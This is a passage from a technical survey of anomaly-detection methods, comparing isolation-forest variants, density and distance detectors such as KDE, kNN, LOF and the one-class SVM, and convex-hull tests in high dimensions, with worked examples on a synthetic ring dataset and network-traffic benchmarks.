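Much of this variation comes from the mix of anomalies. When the groups of anomalies are the same size, the overall AUROC is the average of the groups' AUROCs. With the first test's figures, it would be 0.68 for the centre and one edge group, and 0.76 for the centre and two edge groups.

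The fall from 0.793 to 0.730 is harder to explain. Using more trees reduces random error but doesn't change the average path lengths, so it should not lower the AUROC by 0.06. The hybrid method averages 0.937 in both cases, so its improvement over the standard forest is either 0.14 or 0.21, depending on which baseline is right.

### Tuning without anomalies, and counting visits

Marteau's later method, DiFF-RF, drops the path length and uses only the distance to the leaf's centroid, measured in units of the spread of the training points in that leaf. If δ is the average squared distance per feature, each tree contributes 2^(−αδ), and the anomaly score is the negative of the average over the trees. Here α sets the scale of the distance instead of mixing two scores.

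DiFF-RF can also choose α from normal data alone. It repeatedly divides the data into a part for building the forest and a held-out part, then picks the α for which the highest scores in the two parts match most closely. On the ring, this procedure selected α = 10, and the distance score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for the standard forest. With the three noise features added, the distance score's AUROC was 0.961. These results are stronger evidence for the repair than the earlier experiment, because a developer could have chosen α without seeing an anomaly.

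A second version of DiFF-RF looks for unusual concentrations of inputs. It compares the share of a batch that falls in each leaf with the share of training points there, and raises the scores of inputs in leaves where the batch's share is larger. This could detect a cluster inside a dense region. On the ring with noise features, it raised the AUROC further, to 0.982, but 60% of the inputs in that test were anomalies. Marteau notes that the comparison is not effective when a group of anomalies is hidden in a large amount of normal data.

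### Small gains on network attacks

Marteau and colleagues also tested their hybrid forest on ISCX, a dataset of network traffic from the University of New Brunswick. It covers seven days and includes attacks such as password guessing, infiltration and attempts to overload a server. They divided the traffic into nine types and described it with 50 features. Each forest had 1,024 trees built from subsamples of 512. Marteau used the same dataset in 2020, with 128 trees, each built from a quarter of the training data. The table gives the AUROC for each type.

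| Traffic | Standard forest, 2017 | Hybrid forest, 2017 | Standard forest, 2020 | Leaf distance only, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.922 | 0.962 |
| Image transfer | 0.553 | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.605 |
| Email (POP) | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| Email (IMAP) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Email (SMTP) | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Domain names (DNS) | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.841 |
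| Remote login (SSH) | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| File transfer (FTP) | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Network control (ICMP) | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.996 |

In 2017, the average gain was only 0.003, and the largest was 0.017. Even these gains overstate the hybrid's advantage, because the researchers again chose α to maximise the AUROC. Since α = 1 gives the standard forest, the hybrid could never score below it, and for three types of traffic it only matched it. The researchers acknowledge that the improvements were slight and not always statistically significant.

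The average gain in 2020 was larger, at 0.015, without tuning on anomalies. AUROC also understates some of the improvement when attacks are rare. For SMTP email, average precision, which summarises the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks across thresholds, rose from 0.688 to 0.958. But DiFF-RF also uses a different method to choose which features to cut, so the leaf distance may not account for the whole gain. For web traffic, the standard forest improved by 0.06 between the two papers, more than the leaf distance added in either.

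An improvement on real data doesn't show that the data contain holes, because a distance score can also help with anomalies outside the data by distinguishing near misses from extreme values. The small gains on ISCX don't show that holes are rare in general, because the attacks may mostly lie outside normal traffic, or the features may fail to reveal them. Marteau and colleagues attribute the poor results on image transfers to the features, which fail to reveal attacks encoded inside the images.

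Across all 40 datasets in the 2020 paper, the leaf-distance method ranked significantly better than the standard forest, but on one set of network traffic its AUROC was 0.338, compared with 0.579 for the standard forest. It also took 1,644 seconds on that data, while the standard forest took 71, partly because the standard forest's software was more efficient.

Using known attacks improved detection much more in the 2017 experiment. One version of the hybrid forest also stores the positions of labelled anomalies in its leaves and scores each input by how close it is to those anomalies. With 400 labelled attacks, about 1% of the total, its AUROC on web traffic rose from 0.862 to 0.992.

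The ring shows the risk of relying on such labels. Marteau and colleagues labelled five anomalies near (3, 3). When they gave this new score all the weight, the AUROC for the unlabelled group at the opposite edge fell from about 0.9 to 0.4. An SVM trained to separate normal points from the five labelled anomalies also could no longer detect anomalies in the hole.

### Scoring a leaf by its density

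Other methods score a leaf by how densely points fill it. *Isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) describes a cut that divides a feature's range in half but leaves only 1% of the points on one side. Those points are more unusual than if they had occupied 1% of the range, but the path length increases by one in both cases.

Cortes measures the difference with a ratio:

r = (share of the group's points on one side) / (share of the group's range on that side)

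The ratio is 0.02 in the first case and 1 in the second. Multiplying the ratios along an input's path gives a density score without changing the trees. This score can help because an input in a hole tends to fall in leaves that are large for the number of points they contain. But each tree gives the same score to every input in a leaf, so the centre of the ring scores the same as the normal points that share its leaf. Only the average over many trees can separate them.

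On 17 real datasets, Cortes's recommended version had an average AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.791 for path length. But the AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.841 on a satellite dataset and fell from 0.868 to 0.665 on forest cover. A more direct density estimate, which divides the number of points in a leaf by the leaf's volume, did much worse, averaging 0.680 or 0.574 depending on how Cortes combined the trees. In all of these tests, Cortes scored the same data that the forests were built from, so the results don't show how well the methods would rank new anomalies after training on data without anomalies.

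Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder's *PIDForest* defines anomalies by sparsity. The sparsity of a box is its volume divided by the number of data points in it. A point's score is the highest sparsity of any box that contains it, so a point is anomalous if it lies in a large, nearly empty box.

In principle, this definition detects a hole. If the ring data included one anomaly at (0, 0), that point would be alone in a square of area 4.5, while the ring has about one point per 0.04 units of area. A normal point on the edge of the hole would also score highly, because a box containing it can extend into the empty space.

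Computing the exact score is too slow, so PIDForest approximates it. At each step, it chooses the feature and cut positions that best divide the group into sparse and dense parts, and it can make several cuts on that feature at once. It then scores each leaf by its sparsity and takes the 75th percentile over the trees, so an anomaly can score high even if many trees miss it.

Gopalan and colleagues tested PIDForest on points from two overlapping clusters, counting the 100 least likely points as anomalies. It found more of them than an isolation forest did, mainly because the isolation forest treated points between the two centres as normal. PIDForest also put these points in deep leaves, but the leaves were sparse. The choice of score mattered on real data too. On a mammography dataset, keeping PIDForest's trees but scoring inputs by depth instead of sparsity lowered its AUROC from 0.840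 to 0.783.

On their 12 real datasets, however, PIDForest's average AUROC was only 0.01 higher than the isolation forest's. PIDForest also chooses each cut by looking at one feature at a time, so, like HBOS, it may not find the ring's hole, even though its definition of an anomaly would reveal the hole. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022) write in *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* that PIDForest's cuts are still parallel to the axes and still produce the false corners.

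### Curved cuts and balls

Xu and colleagues argue that both defects come from straight cuts. Their Deep Isolation Forest passes the data through 50 small, untrained neural networks with random weights. Each network turns an input into a new set of features, and the method builds six ordinary isolation trees on each set. A straight cut on one of the new features corresponds to a curved cut in the original data.

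This could work on the ring because one cut on a feature that increases with distance from the centre could separate the hole from the ring. Random networks won't produce exactly that feature, but some may come close enough to make the centre stand out. Xu and colleagues show several new versions of a ring dataset in which the central anomalies are easier to isolate, but they give no AUROC for it. Their maps of Hariri and colleagues' three synthetic datasets show smoother scores and no false corners.

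The method also measures how far the input's value is from the cut position at each cut, averages these distances, and multiplies the average by the usual path-length score. A small distance suggests that the cut passed through a dense area close to the input.

Xu and colleagues compared several forests on ten real datasets. On the nine that all the forests could process, the average AUROC was 0.829 for the standard forest, 0.857 for PIDForest, 0.888 for the extended forest and 0.926 for the deep forest. Four of the nine come from the same collection of network traffic and differ only in attack type. On those four, sloping cuts alone gave most of the improvement. On the forest cover and space shuttle datasets, sloping cuts did slightly worse than standard ones, while the deep forest did much better, raising the AUROC from 0.888 to 0.972 on forest cover and from 0.862 to 0.941 on space shuttle.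 These two datasets may have holes or bends that only curved cuts can follow, but the deep forest's new score may also have contributed.

Another method, iNNE, replaces the tree's cuts with balls. As Cao and colleagues describe, it draws a small subsample and puts a ball around each point, just large enough to reach that point's nearest neighbour. An input outside every ball gets the highest possible score, 1. An input inside one or more balls gets a score based on the smallest of them:

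score = 1 − (radius of the ball around the centre's nearest neighbour) / (radius of the ball)

Here "the centre" means the subsampled point at the middle of that smallest ball. The method averages the scores over many subsamples.

When 64 points are drawn from the ring, neighbours are typically about 0.4 apart, while the middle of the hole is at least 1.5 from any of them. The middle therefore lies outside almost every ball and gets a score close to 1. The false corners also score close to 1, because balls have no preferred direction. However, developers must again put all the features on a comparable scale. Xu and colleagues add that methods of this kind rely on anomalies being far from other points, which is not true of anomalies that form a cluster in the training data.

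A forest that measures distances is much like a detector that looks for the nearest training points. In the example from *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, detectors of that kind found the two anomalies at the centre of the circle.

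## Density and distance detectors and where they fail

The centre of the ring is at least 1.5 from every training point, while a point in the ring itself usually has a training point about 0.1 away. A detector that measures how close the training data are can therefore tell the hole from the ring. But each such detector has a setting that determines what counts as "close", and a bad value makes the hole look normal again.

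### Kernel density and nearest neighbours

Kernel density estimation (KDE) puts a small bell-shaped bump on every training point and adds up the height of all the bumps at the input. For n training points with d features and bumps of width h, the estimated density is

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

The anomaly score is −log p(x), so inputs in regions of low density score as more unusual. The detector stores the whole training set and, in its simplest form, measures the distance from each new input to every stored point. With a million training points and 50 features, one query takes 50 million subtractions, whereas a standard isolation forest needs at most 800 comparisons.

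A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector also stores every training point, but it scores an input by its average distance to only the k closest ones. With k = 5, the centre of the ring scores about 1.5 and a typical point on the ring scores about 0.19.

KDE and kNN measure nearly the same thing. KDE measures how much data lies within a fixed distance of a point, and kNN measures how far from the point it must reach to include a fixed amount of data. Zheng and colleagues justify comparing the isolation forest only with kNN by noting that a density estimate with box-shaped bumps tends to behave like kNN. They measure distance by summing the absolute differences across features, because this suits the forest's rectangular cells. The figures here use straight-line distance, which is more common.

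### Comparing a point with its neighbours

The local outlier factor (LOF) asks whether an input is in a sparser place than its neighbours are. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, define it in three steps. The k-distance of a training point o is the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from x to o is the ordinary distance, unless x is closer to o than that k-distance:

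reach(x, o) = max{k-distance(o), |x − o|}

This smooths out random differences among points that are very close together. The local density of x is one divided by its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours. The LOF is then the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of x:

density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, o) over the k neighbours o)

LOF(x) = (average of density(o) over the k neighbours o) / density(x)

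An input deep inside a cluster is about as crowded as its neighbours, so its LOF is close to 1. With k = 20, the centre of the ring has an average reachability distance of about 1.54, compared with about 0.6 for its neighbours on the inner edge, so its LOF is roughly 2.5.

To score new inputs, a monitor can store each training point with its k-distance and local density. Scoring an input then takes one search for its k nearest neighbours and k look-ups of their stored values. A search index can avoid measuring the distance to every training point, but only when there are few features. In tests by Breunig and colleagues, the time to find all the neighbourhoods grew almost in proportion to the size of the dataset with two or five features, but the index worked much less well with ten or twenty.

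LOF also has trouble with repeated values. If a training set contains more than k copies of the same reading, their reachability distances to one another are zero, so their density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions. Developers who work with rounded sensor readings may need this fix.

### Gaussian mixtures and the one-class SVM

A Gaussian mixture summarises the data with K bell-shaped components, each with its own weight wₖ, mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ:

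p(x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here N is the multivariate normal density. After fitting, the detector can discard the training data. A single Gaussian requires storing d + d(d + 1)/2 numbers, as Mozharovskyi and Valla note for the Mahalanobis distance. With 50 features, each component requires 1,325 numbers plus a weight. Scoring a query requires computing K Mahalanobis distances, regardless of the size of the training set.

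Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, skip the density and look for a region that new normal inputs rarely leave. Their work led to the one-class support vector machine (SVM). With a radial (Gaussian) kernel, it computes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ|x − xᵢ|²) − b

and flags x if f(x) is negative. The weights αᵢ are non-negative and add up to one. None can exceed 1/(νn), where the developer chooses ν, and at most a share ν of the training points can end up outside the region. The detector stores only the points with positive weights, the support vectors. With ν = 5% and 1,000 training points, no weight can exceed 0.02, so there must be at least 50 support vectors.

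The number γ sets the kernel's width, which is 1/√(2γ) in the units of h. Setting ν to 1 makes every weight equal to 1/n, and the sum becomes a kernel density estimate, apart from a constant. When the kernel is very wide, exp(−γr²) is close to 1 − γr² for every distance r in the data. The sum then depends only on the distance from x to a weighted average of the support vectors, so the accepted region is a ball, which is convex and contains the hole.

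Support vector data description draws the smallest ball around the data. *One-class Classification* describes the same range for this method, from a density estimate to a sphere. With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods find the same boundary.

| Method | What it stores | Work for one query | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | All n training points | n distances | Width h |
| kNN | All n training points | Up to n distances | Number of neighbours k |
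| LOF | All n points, each with a k-distance and a density | A kNN search and k look-ups | Number of neighbours k |
| Gaussian mixture | A weight, mean and covariance per component | K Mahalanobis distances | Number of components K |
| One-class SVM | Support vectors and their weights | One distance per support vector | Kernel width and ν |

### How a bad setting hides the hole

For the ring, we can calculate what KDE gives on average. The true density is the same everywhere in the ring, and the estimate at x, as a fraction of it, is the probability that a Gaussian step of width h from x lands in the ring. From the centre, this is

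exp(−1.5² / 2h²) − exp(−4² / 2h²)

With h = 0.3, the inner edge is five widths away and the result is about 0.000004. With h = 2, it is less than one width away and the result is 0.62.

| Width h | Centre of the hole | Middle of the ring | Outer edge of the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000004 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

When the bumps have a width h of 2, the estimated density is higher in the hole than on the ring of data. Bumps from all sides of the ring overlap in the middle, while those at the outer edge spread into empty space. With a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs, the detector stops flagging the centre once h exceeds about 1.2.

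A very small width causes a different problem, which is with the threshold. If h is 0.02, the nearest training point dominates the sum, so KDE ranks inputs much as a kNN detector with k = 1 would, and the centre still gets the highest anomaly score. But each training point gets at least the full height of its own bump, while about half of new normal points have no training point within 0.1, and a training point at that distance contributes only 0.000004 of a bump's height. A threshold set on the training points would therefore flag almost every new input. A threshold set on held-out data would be usable.

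Clean data can also help a developer choose the width h, without examples of anomalies. The developer can pick the width that gives held-out normal points the highest average log density, which would rule out h = 2. At that width, the estimated density at held-out ring points is about half the true density, while at h = 0.3 it is close to the true density except near the edges.

The kNN detector does better on the ring. At the same 5% false alarm rate, it misses an anomaly at the centre only when k exceeds roughly 300 of the 1,000 training points. With k that large, the neighbours of a point on the outer edge stretch across much of the ring, while the centre has data on every side. LOF fails in a similar way, with a value close to 1 at the centre when k = 300.

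Using too few components in a mixture has the same effect as using too wide a kernel. When ellipses are fitted to slices of the ring, as earlier, the density at the ring's centre is 38% of the density at each component's mean with two components, and about 0.1% with eight.

The one-class SVM works with a wider kernel than KDE because training sets the weight of each point. With ν = 5%, it flags the centre up to a width of about 2.4, twice the limit for KDE. Near that limit, its support vectors lie along the outer edge, so the score is higher there than at the centre. A developer still has to find a suitable width. In the tests by Marteau and colleagues, the SVM that matched the hybrid forest had its width tuned on labelled anomalies.

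### Normal regions of unequal density

Using one definition of "close" for all the data works badly when some normal regions are much denser than others. Suppose neighbouring points are 0.1 apart in one cluster and 1 apart in another, and an anomaly appears 0.5 from the edge of the dense cluster. A kNN detector with a small k scores the anomaly a little over 0.5, while normal points in the sparse cluster score 1 or more. KDE with a kernel width of 0.3 estimates the density at the anomaly to be about five times that inside the sparse cluster. Neither detector can flag the anomaly without also flagging most of the sparse cluster.

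Breunig and colleagues proved a version of this for an older rule, which flags a point if at least a given share of the data lies more than a given distance away. Their example has a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100 and two outliers, one of them just outside the dense cluster. If that outlier is closer to the dense cluster than points in the sparse cluster are to one another, no choice of share and distance flags it without also flagging points in the sparse cluster.

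LOF works best on this problem. The anomaly is about five times as far from its neighbours as they are from one another, so its LOF is around 5, while points in both clusters have values near 1. A Gaussian mixture can also work if each cluster gets its own component, because each component has its own spread. But LOF doesn't require the developer to know the number of clusters.

Ting, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a related bias in *Mass Distribution versus Density Distribution in the Context of Clustering*. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, finds points above a single density threshold. It misses sparse clusters when the threshold is high and merges neighbouring dense clusters when it is low. Ting and colleagues argue that later algorithms mostly moved the problem elsewhere, and that it would remain even if we knew the density exactly.

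Their remedy changes the measure of similarity. They repeatedly draw a small subsample and divide the space into cells around its points. Each cell is either a ball, as in iNNE, or the region closest to its point. The similarity of two inputs is the share of these divisions in which both fall in the same cell. Cells are larger where data are sparse, so two inputs a given distance apart count as more similar in a sparse region than in a dense one. LOF makes a comparable adjustment by dividing by the neighbours' density. The paper's results concern clustering, so they only indirectly support using this similarity to detect anomalies.

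### Rare inputs that are perfectly normal

A density detector can flag legitimate data even when its density estimate is exact. The pump described earlier spends 97% of its time near 1,000 revolutions per minute and 3% near 3,000, with a standard deviation of 50 around each speed. The density peak at 3,000 is about 3% as high as the peak at 1,000. A detector set to flag the 5% of normal readings with the lowest density will therefore flag every reading near 3,000, along with the outer 2% of those near 1,000.

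A convex detector raised the same false alarm when its region shrank to exclude the gap at 2,000. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the density detector would accept most readings at 3,000 and still flag the gap. A developer may therefore do better with a lower false alarm rate than the one that looks safest.

LOF again does best here, if k is smaller than the number of training points in the rare state. Of 1,000 training readings, about 30 are near 3,000. With k = 20, their neighbours are all at the same speed, and their LOF is close to 1. With k = 40, each has at least ten neighbours at the other speed, 2,000 revolutions away, so LOF no longer compares it only with readings from the rare state.

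No choice of k helps when a legitimate input has no close match. Breunig and colleagues computed LOF for 375 footballers in the German Bundesliga, using each player's position, number of games and goals per game, and some of the highest values went to correct records. Michael Preetz, the league's top scorer, had the highest value, 1.87. Hans-Jörg Butt, the only goalkeeper to score, ranked third. He took penalties for his team and had seven goals.

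*Unsupervised Machine Learning for Detecting Structural Anomalies in European Regional Statistics* (Oancea, 2026) applied five detectors, including LOF, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest, to data on income, unemployment, education and population density in 260 regions. It counted a region as anomalous if at least three detectors flagged it. The anomalous regions included Brussels, Vienna, Berlin and Prague, as well as poorer regions such as Extremadura in Spain. Oancea interprets these anomalies as real differences between regions, not necessarily as errors in the data.

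The number of flags in such a study is a poor measure of how many anomalies there are. Oancea set LOF and the isolation forest to flag 5% of the data, so each would flag about 13 of the 260 regions even if nothing was wrong. Requiring agreement among detectors removes some flags that only one method raises, but all five can still flag a region whose profile is unusual but correct.

### Anomalies inside the training data

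Every training point, including any that shouldn't be there, makes its surroundings look more normal. With a kernel width of 0.3, one stray reading at the centre of the ring raises KDE's estimate there from 0.000004 to about 0.08 of the ring's density. That is still low enough to flag, and it would take roughly seven strays in the same spot to reach the 5% threshold.

A kNN detector with k = 1 is much more fragile than one with k = 5, because a single stray training point gives any later input at the same place a score of zero. With k = 5, the other four neighbours are about 1.5 away, so the average distance is about 1.2 and the detector still flags the input.

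Anomalies that cluster together are harder to detect. Suppose the training data contain six anomalies at the centre, all within 0.01 of one another. With k = 5, the nearest neighbours of each anomaly are the other five, so the group looks more normal than any point in the ring. With k = 10, half of the neighbours are in the ring, and the average distance rises to about 0.75, far above the normal range.

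Breunig and colleagues show how LOF scores change with k, the number of neighbours, using groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The ten-point group stands out for k between 10 and 35. The 35-point group looks normal until k reaches 45. Its neighbourhoods start to include the ten-point group at k = 36, so the two behave like one group of 45 points. A point in this combined group has only 44 others to draw on, so at k = 45 at least one neighbour must come from the large group. Points in the large group keep LOF scores near 1 throughout.

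The original LOF paper recommends computing LOF for a range of k and using the highest value for each point. The range should start at 10 or more, because smaller values can make points in evenly spread data look anomalous. It should end at the size of the largest group that the developer would still call anomalous. LOF can't distinguish a group of 35 points caused by a fault from one caused by a rare operating state.

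For groups of anomalies inside the data, kNN or LOF with k larger than the group's size is the best choice. For groups beyond the edge of the data, an isolation forest often works and doesn't require choosing k. If the training data contain no anomalies, grouped anomalies can't make one another look normal, because a monitor that scores inputs one at a time compares each anomaly only with normal points, however many arrive together. A later section gives measured scores for clustered anomalies.

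The one-class SVM has particular trouble when its training data contains outliers. Boiar and colleagues observed that outliers tend to become support vectors, which define the boundary used to detect them. In data with two clusters and scattered noise, removing the 25 most extreme points at once missed a whole group of outliers and removed some points near a normal cluster instead. Retraining after each removal helped, but outliers still kept empty space inside the boundary. Scoring each point with an SVM trained on all the others also missed some outliers, because the training data still included their neighbours from the same group.

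Combining the two techniques worked much better. The method scores each point with an SVM trained without it, removes the worst-scoring point and repeats, which exposes the next member of the group. Retraining for every point in every round would be far too slow. But leaving out a point with zero weight doesn't change the boundary, so the method only needs to retrain for the support vectors. It can also remove points in batches. A developer who suspects a "normal" training set contains faults could use this method to clean the set before fitting the final monitor.

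### Features that distort distance

Distances depend on the units of each feature. Suppose the ring's horizontal coordinate is in metres and its vertical coordinate is in millimetres. A vertical difference of 0.1 metres then counts as 100, while the ring is only 8 wide horizontally. The centre's nearest neighbours become the many points on the left and right of the ring that have almost the same vertical coordinate. Roughly one normal point in seven would then look more unusual than the centre.

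Standardising each feature to the same spread, as Oancea did, fixes this but doesn't remove skew. In features such as population density, a few very large values can stretch the scale and push the ordinary values close together.

An isolation forest handles arbitrary units best because it doesn't use distances. A Gaussian mixture with full covariance matrices also handles them, since changing a feature's units changes its mean and spread by the same factor. Numerical problems can still arise when features have very different scales.

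Irrelevant features cause problems even when they are scaled correctly. Adding ten features of pure noise to the ring, each with the same variance as its coordinates, adds about 91 on average to the squared distance between two points. Without them, the squared distance from the centre of the hole to its nearest edge is only 2.25. When the developer has a model's prediction to work with, the best remedy is to weight features by how much they affect it, as outPro does. Having many features also causes problems when all of them are relevant, as the next section explains.

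### Unusual concentrations

For the reason given in the first section, none of these detectors can find a suspicious cluster inside a dense region by scoring one input at a time. KDE, kNN and LOF all give normal scores to the 30 inputs out of 1,000 that landed near (2.5, 0) in the ring. Adding those inputs to the training data later would make that spot look even more normal.

The solution is to compare the density of the batch with that of the training data. With a width of 0.3, a density estimate fitted to the batch of 1,000 inputs is about three times as high at (2.5, 0) as one fitted to the training data. But if the same 30 inputs arrived among 100,000 normal ones, the batch's estimate would be only about 2% higher, too little to notice.

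Marteau's visit counts, described in the previous section, apply the same idea to the leaves of a forest. When Marteau tested visit frequency on its own, it separated the anomalies at the ring's edge reasonably well but still missed those at the centre. Comparing densities works best when added to a distance score, which can flag the inputs in the hole one at a time.

### The three families compared

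The table assumes clean training unless it says otherwise, features on comparable scales and a threshold set on held-out normal data.

| Kind of anomaly | Convex boundary | Isolation forest | KDE and kNN | LOF | Gaussian mixture | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far beyond the range of the data | Flags | Usually flags | Flag | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Empty corner level with two clusters | Hull or ellipse flags; box misses | Often misses | Flag | Flags | Flags | Flags |
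| Hole or gap inside the data | Misses | Often misses | Flag if h or k is small enough | Flags if k is small enough | Flags with enough components | Flags if the kernel is narrow enough |
| Just outside a dense cluster, when another is sparse | Flags only outside its region | Varies | Often miss | Flags | Flags if each cluster has a component | Can miss |
| Tight group already in the training data | Often misses | Often flags beyond the edge | kNN flags if k exceeds the group; KDE can miss | Flags if k exceeds the group | Misses if a component fits the group | Can miss |
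| Unusual concentration in a dense region, scored singly | Misses | Misses | Miss | Misses | Misses | Misses |

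## Hulls and densities in high dimensions

The ring has two features, while a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072. With that many features, almost every new normal input falls outside the convex hull of the training data, so a hull test flags nearly everything. The data still has gaps, and a density estimate can assign its highest density to an input that looks like nothing in the training set.

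### How many points it takes to fill a hull

An input is outside the hull if some plane separates it from all the training points. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian, in which each of d features varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A typical sample lies about √d from the centre. The plane through that sample, perpendicular to the line from the centre, has a share Φ(−√d) of the distribution beyond it, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

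| Features | Share of the data beyond the plane | Expected number among 50,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 3,900 |
| 10 | 0.08% | 39 |
| 20 | 0.0004% | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.000002% | 0.001 |

With 20 features, usually no training point lies beyond the plane, so the new sample is outside the hull. For every ten features added, it takes more than 100 times as many training points to put a new sample inside the hull.

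Bárány and Füredi proved a related result in 1988 for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As Bárány (2001) restates it, the probability that none of n points lies in the hull of the others approaches 1 as d grows if n is below 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if n is above d × 2^(d/2). For 100 features, the lower threshold is about 10 trillion points. With fewer points than that, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of the existing ones.

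*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) misquotes the theorem, stating that a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull once n exceeds the lower limit. Exceeding even the upper limit guarantees only that at least one of the points is inside the hull of the others. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of the volume lies in an outer shell whose thickness is 0.7% of the radius, and the plane argument shows that a new point is unlikely to fall inside the hull of fewer than 10⁹⁰ training points. Correcting the mistake therefore strengthens the paper's case that learning in high dimensions amounts to extrapolation.

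*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the hull test fails even sooner when there are more features than training points. Three points in three-dimensional space, for instance, form only a triangle, and a new point will almost never lie in its plane.

### Real images and learned features

Balestriero and colleagues measured how often test images fall inside the hull of the training images in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs of animals and objects) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). They varied the number of pixel values by keeping either a patch from the centre of each image or a shrunken copy of the whole. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, and was negligible well before the patches or copies reached the size of a full image.

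They then looked at the features of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, after training on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random and found these shares of test images inside the training hull:

| Dataset | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

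The Gaussian calculation gives roughly the same picture, with most new points inside the hull at 10 features and almost none at 30.

The number of training points needed for new data to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not on the number of ways the data vary. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of training points needed grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through, even though a single number describes each position on it. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, adding more dimensions around the slice made no difference.

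They also showed that two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data can be misleading. No corner of a hypercube lies in the hull of the others, but when they flattened the corners with eight standard methods, including t-SNE, many appeared to be surrounded by others. This is a reason for caution about the hull-volume detector of Itai and colleagues, which reduces its data to two dimensions before computing a hull.

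### Do models always extrapolate?

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as making predictions inside the hull of the training data and extrapolation as making them outside it. It argued that a model must extrapolate to do well on data that vary in many ways, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its boundary. Balestriero and colleagues later concluded that current models do extrapolate, since they perform well on test images that are nearly all outside the hull, and that being inside or outside the hull gives little indication of how well a model will do.

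Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that earlier work had measured the hull in the wrong space. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compressed the 128 values in each network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the original network's accuracy, and in a space that small nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images. The more accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

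This doesn't refute the measurements, because a non-linear compression can move a point from outside the hull to inside it. The two papers use different coordinates, and neither shows which set is right for deciding whether a model interpolates. In both papers, the hull is a poor guide to a model's performance.

Bonnasse-Gahot also compared hull membership with distance to the nearest training image as predictors of errors. With 16 compressed features, about half of the test images were inside the hull, which made the comparison possible. Distance was the better predictor in most of the tests. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it were usually classified correctly. François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, had described this pattern as "local generalization". The experiment supports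 using distance to predict errors on familiar kinds of input, but it did not test unfamiliar kinds, because all the test images came from the same datasets as the training images.

### Gaps that survive in high dimensions

Anomalies can lie inside the hull of the training data even in high dimensions. New normal inputs rarely fall there, but anomalies can come from a different source. For example, the average of any two training photographs is inside the hull by definition, however many pixels they have. It looks like a double exposure, which may be unlike anything in the training set.

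Suppose the data have 100 features and form two round clusters of 1,000 training points each, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 40 apart along the first feature. The point halfway between the two clusters' averages is inside the hull, but its nearest training point is about 19 away. A new normal sample is typically about 11 from its nearest training point, yet it is almost certainly outside the hull. A hull test would accept the point in the gap and flag the normal sample.

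Other anomalies in the gap are outside the hull, but some convex detectors still miss them. One example is a point whose first feature is 0, midway between the clusters, and whose other 99 features have ordinary values. An ellipsoid fitted to all the data stretches along the first feature to cover both clusters, so it covers the gap too. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages about 99 for such points and 100 for normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 14 for both. The AUROC is about 0.48, slightly worse than chance. A kNN detector would flag such a point easily, because the nearest training point is about 21 away.

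Distances are less helpful when the gap is narrower. If the centres are only 10 apart, a plot of the first feature still shows an obvious empty stretch between them. But being in the middle of it adds only about 24 to an input's average squared distance from a cluster's training points, while squared distances between normal points in the same cluster average 200, with a standard deviation of 28. Variation in the other 99 features hides most of the difference, even if all of them matter to the model.

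Curved data give the same result even with few features. If the training points lie on a thin circle, their hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle. The polygon contains the circle's empty middle, but every new normal point falls just outside it, on the arc between two corners. REx uses a similar picture to show that each normal point can lie outside the hull of the others, even in two dimensions.

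A neural network can create this kind of curve. In an example from Bonnasse-Gahot, two artificial neurons respond most strongly to different values of a single quantity, such as an angle. Suppose the training data contain only two values of that quantity. The values between them are inside the hull when we measure the quantity itself. But when we plot one neuron's activity against the other's, the hull is the straight segment between the two training points, and the values in between follow an arc outside it.

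### The empty centre of a Gaussian

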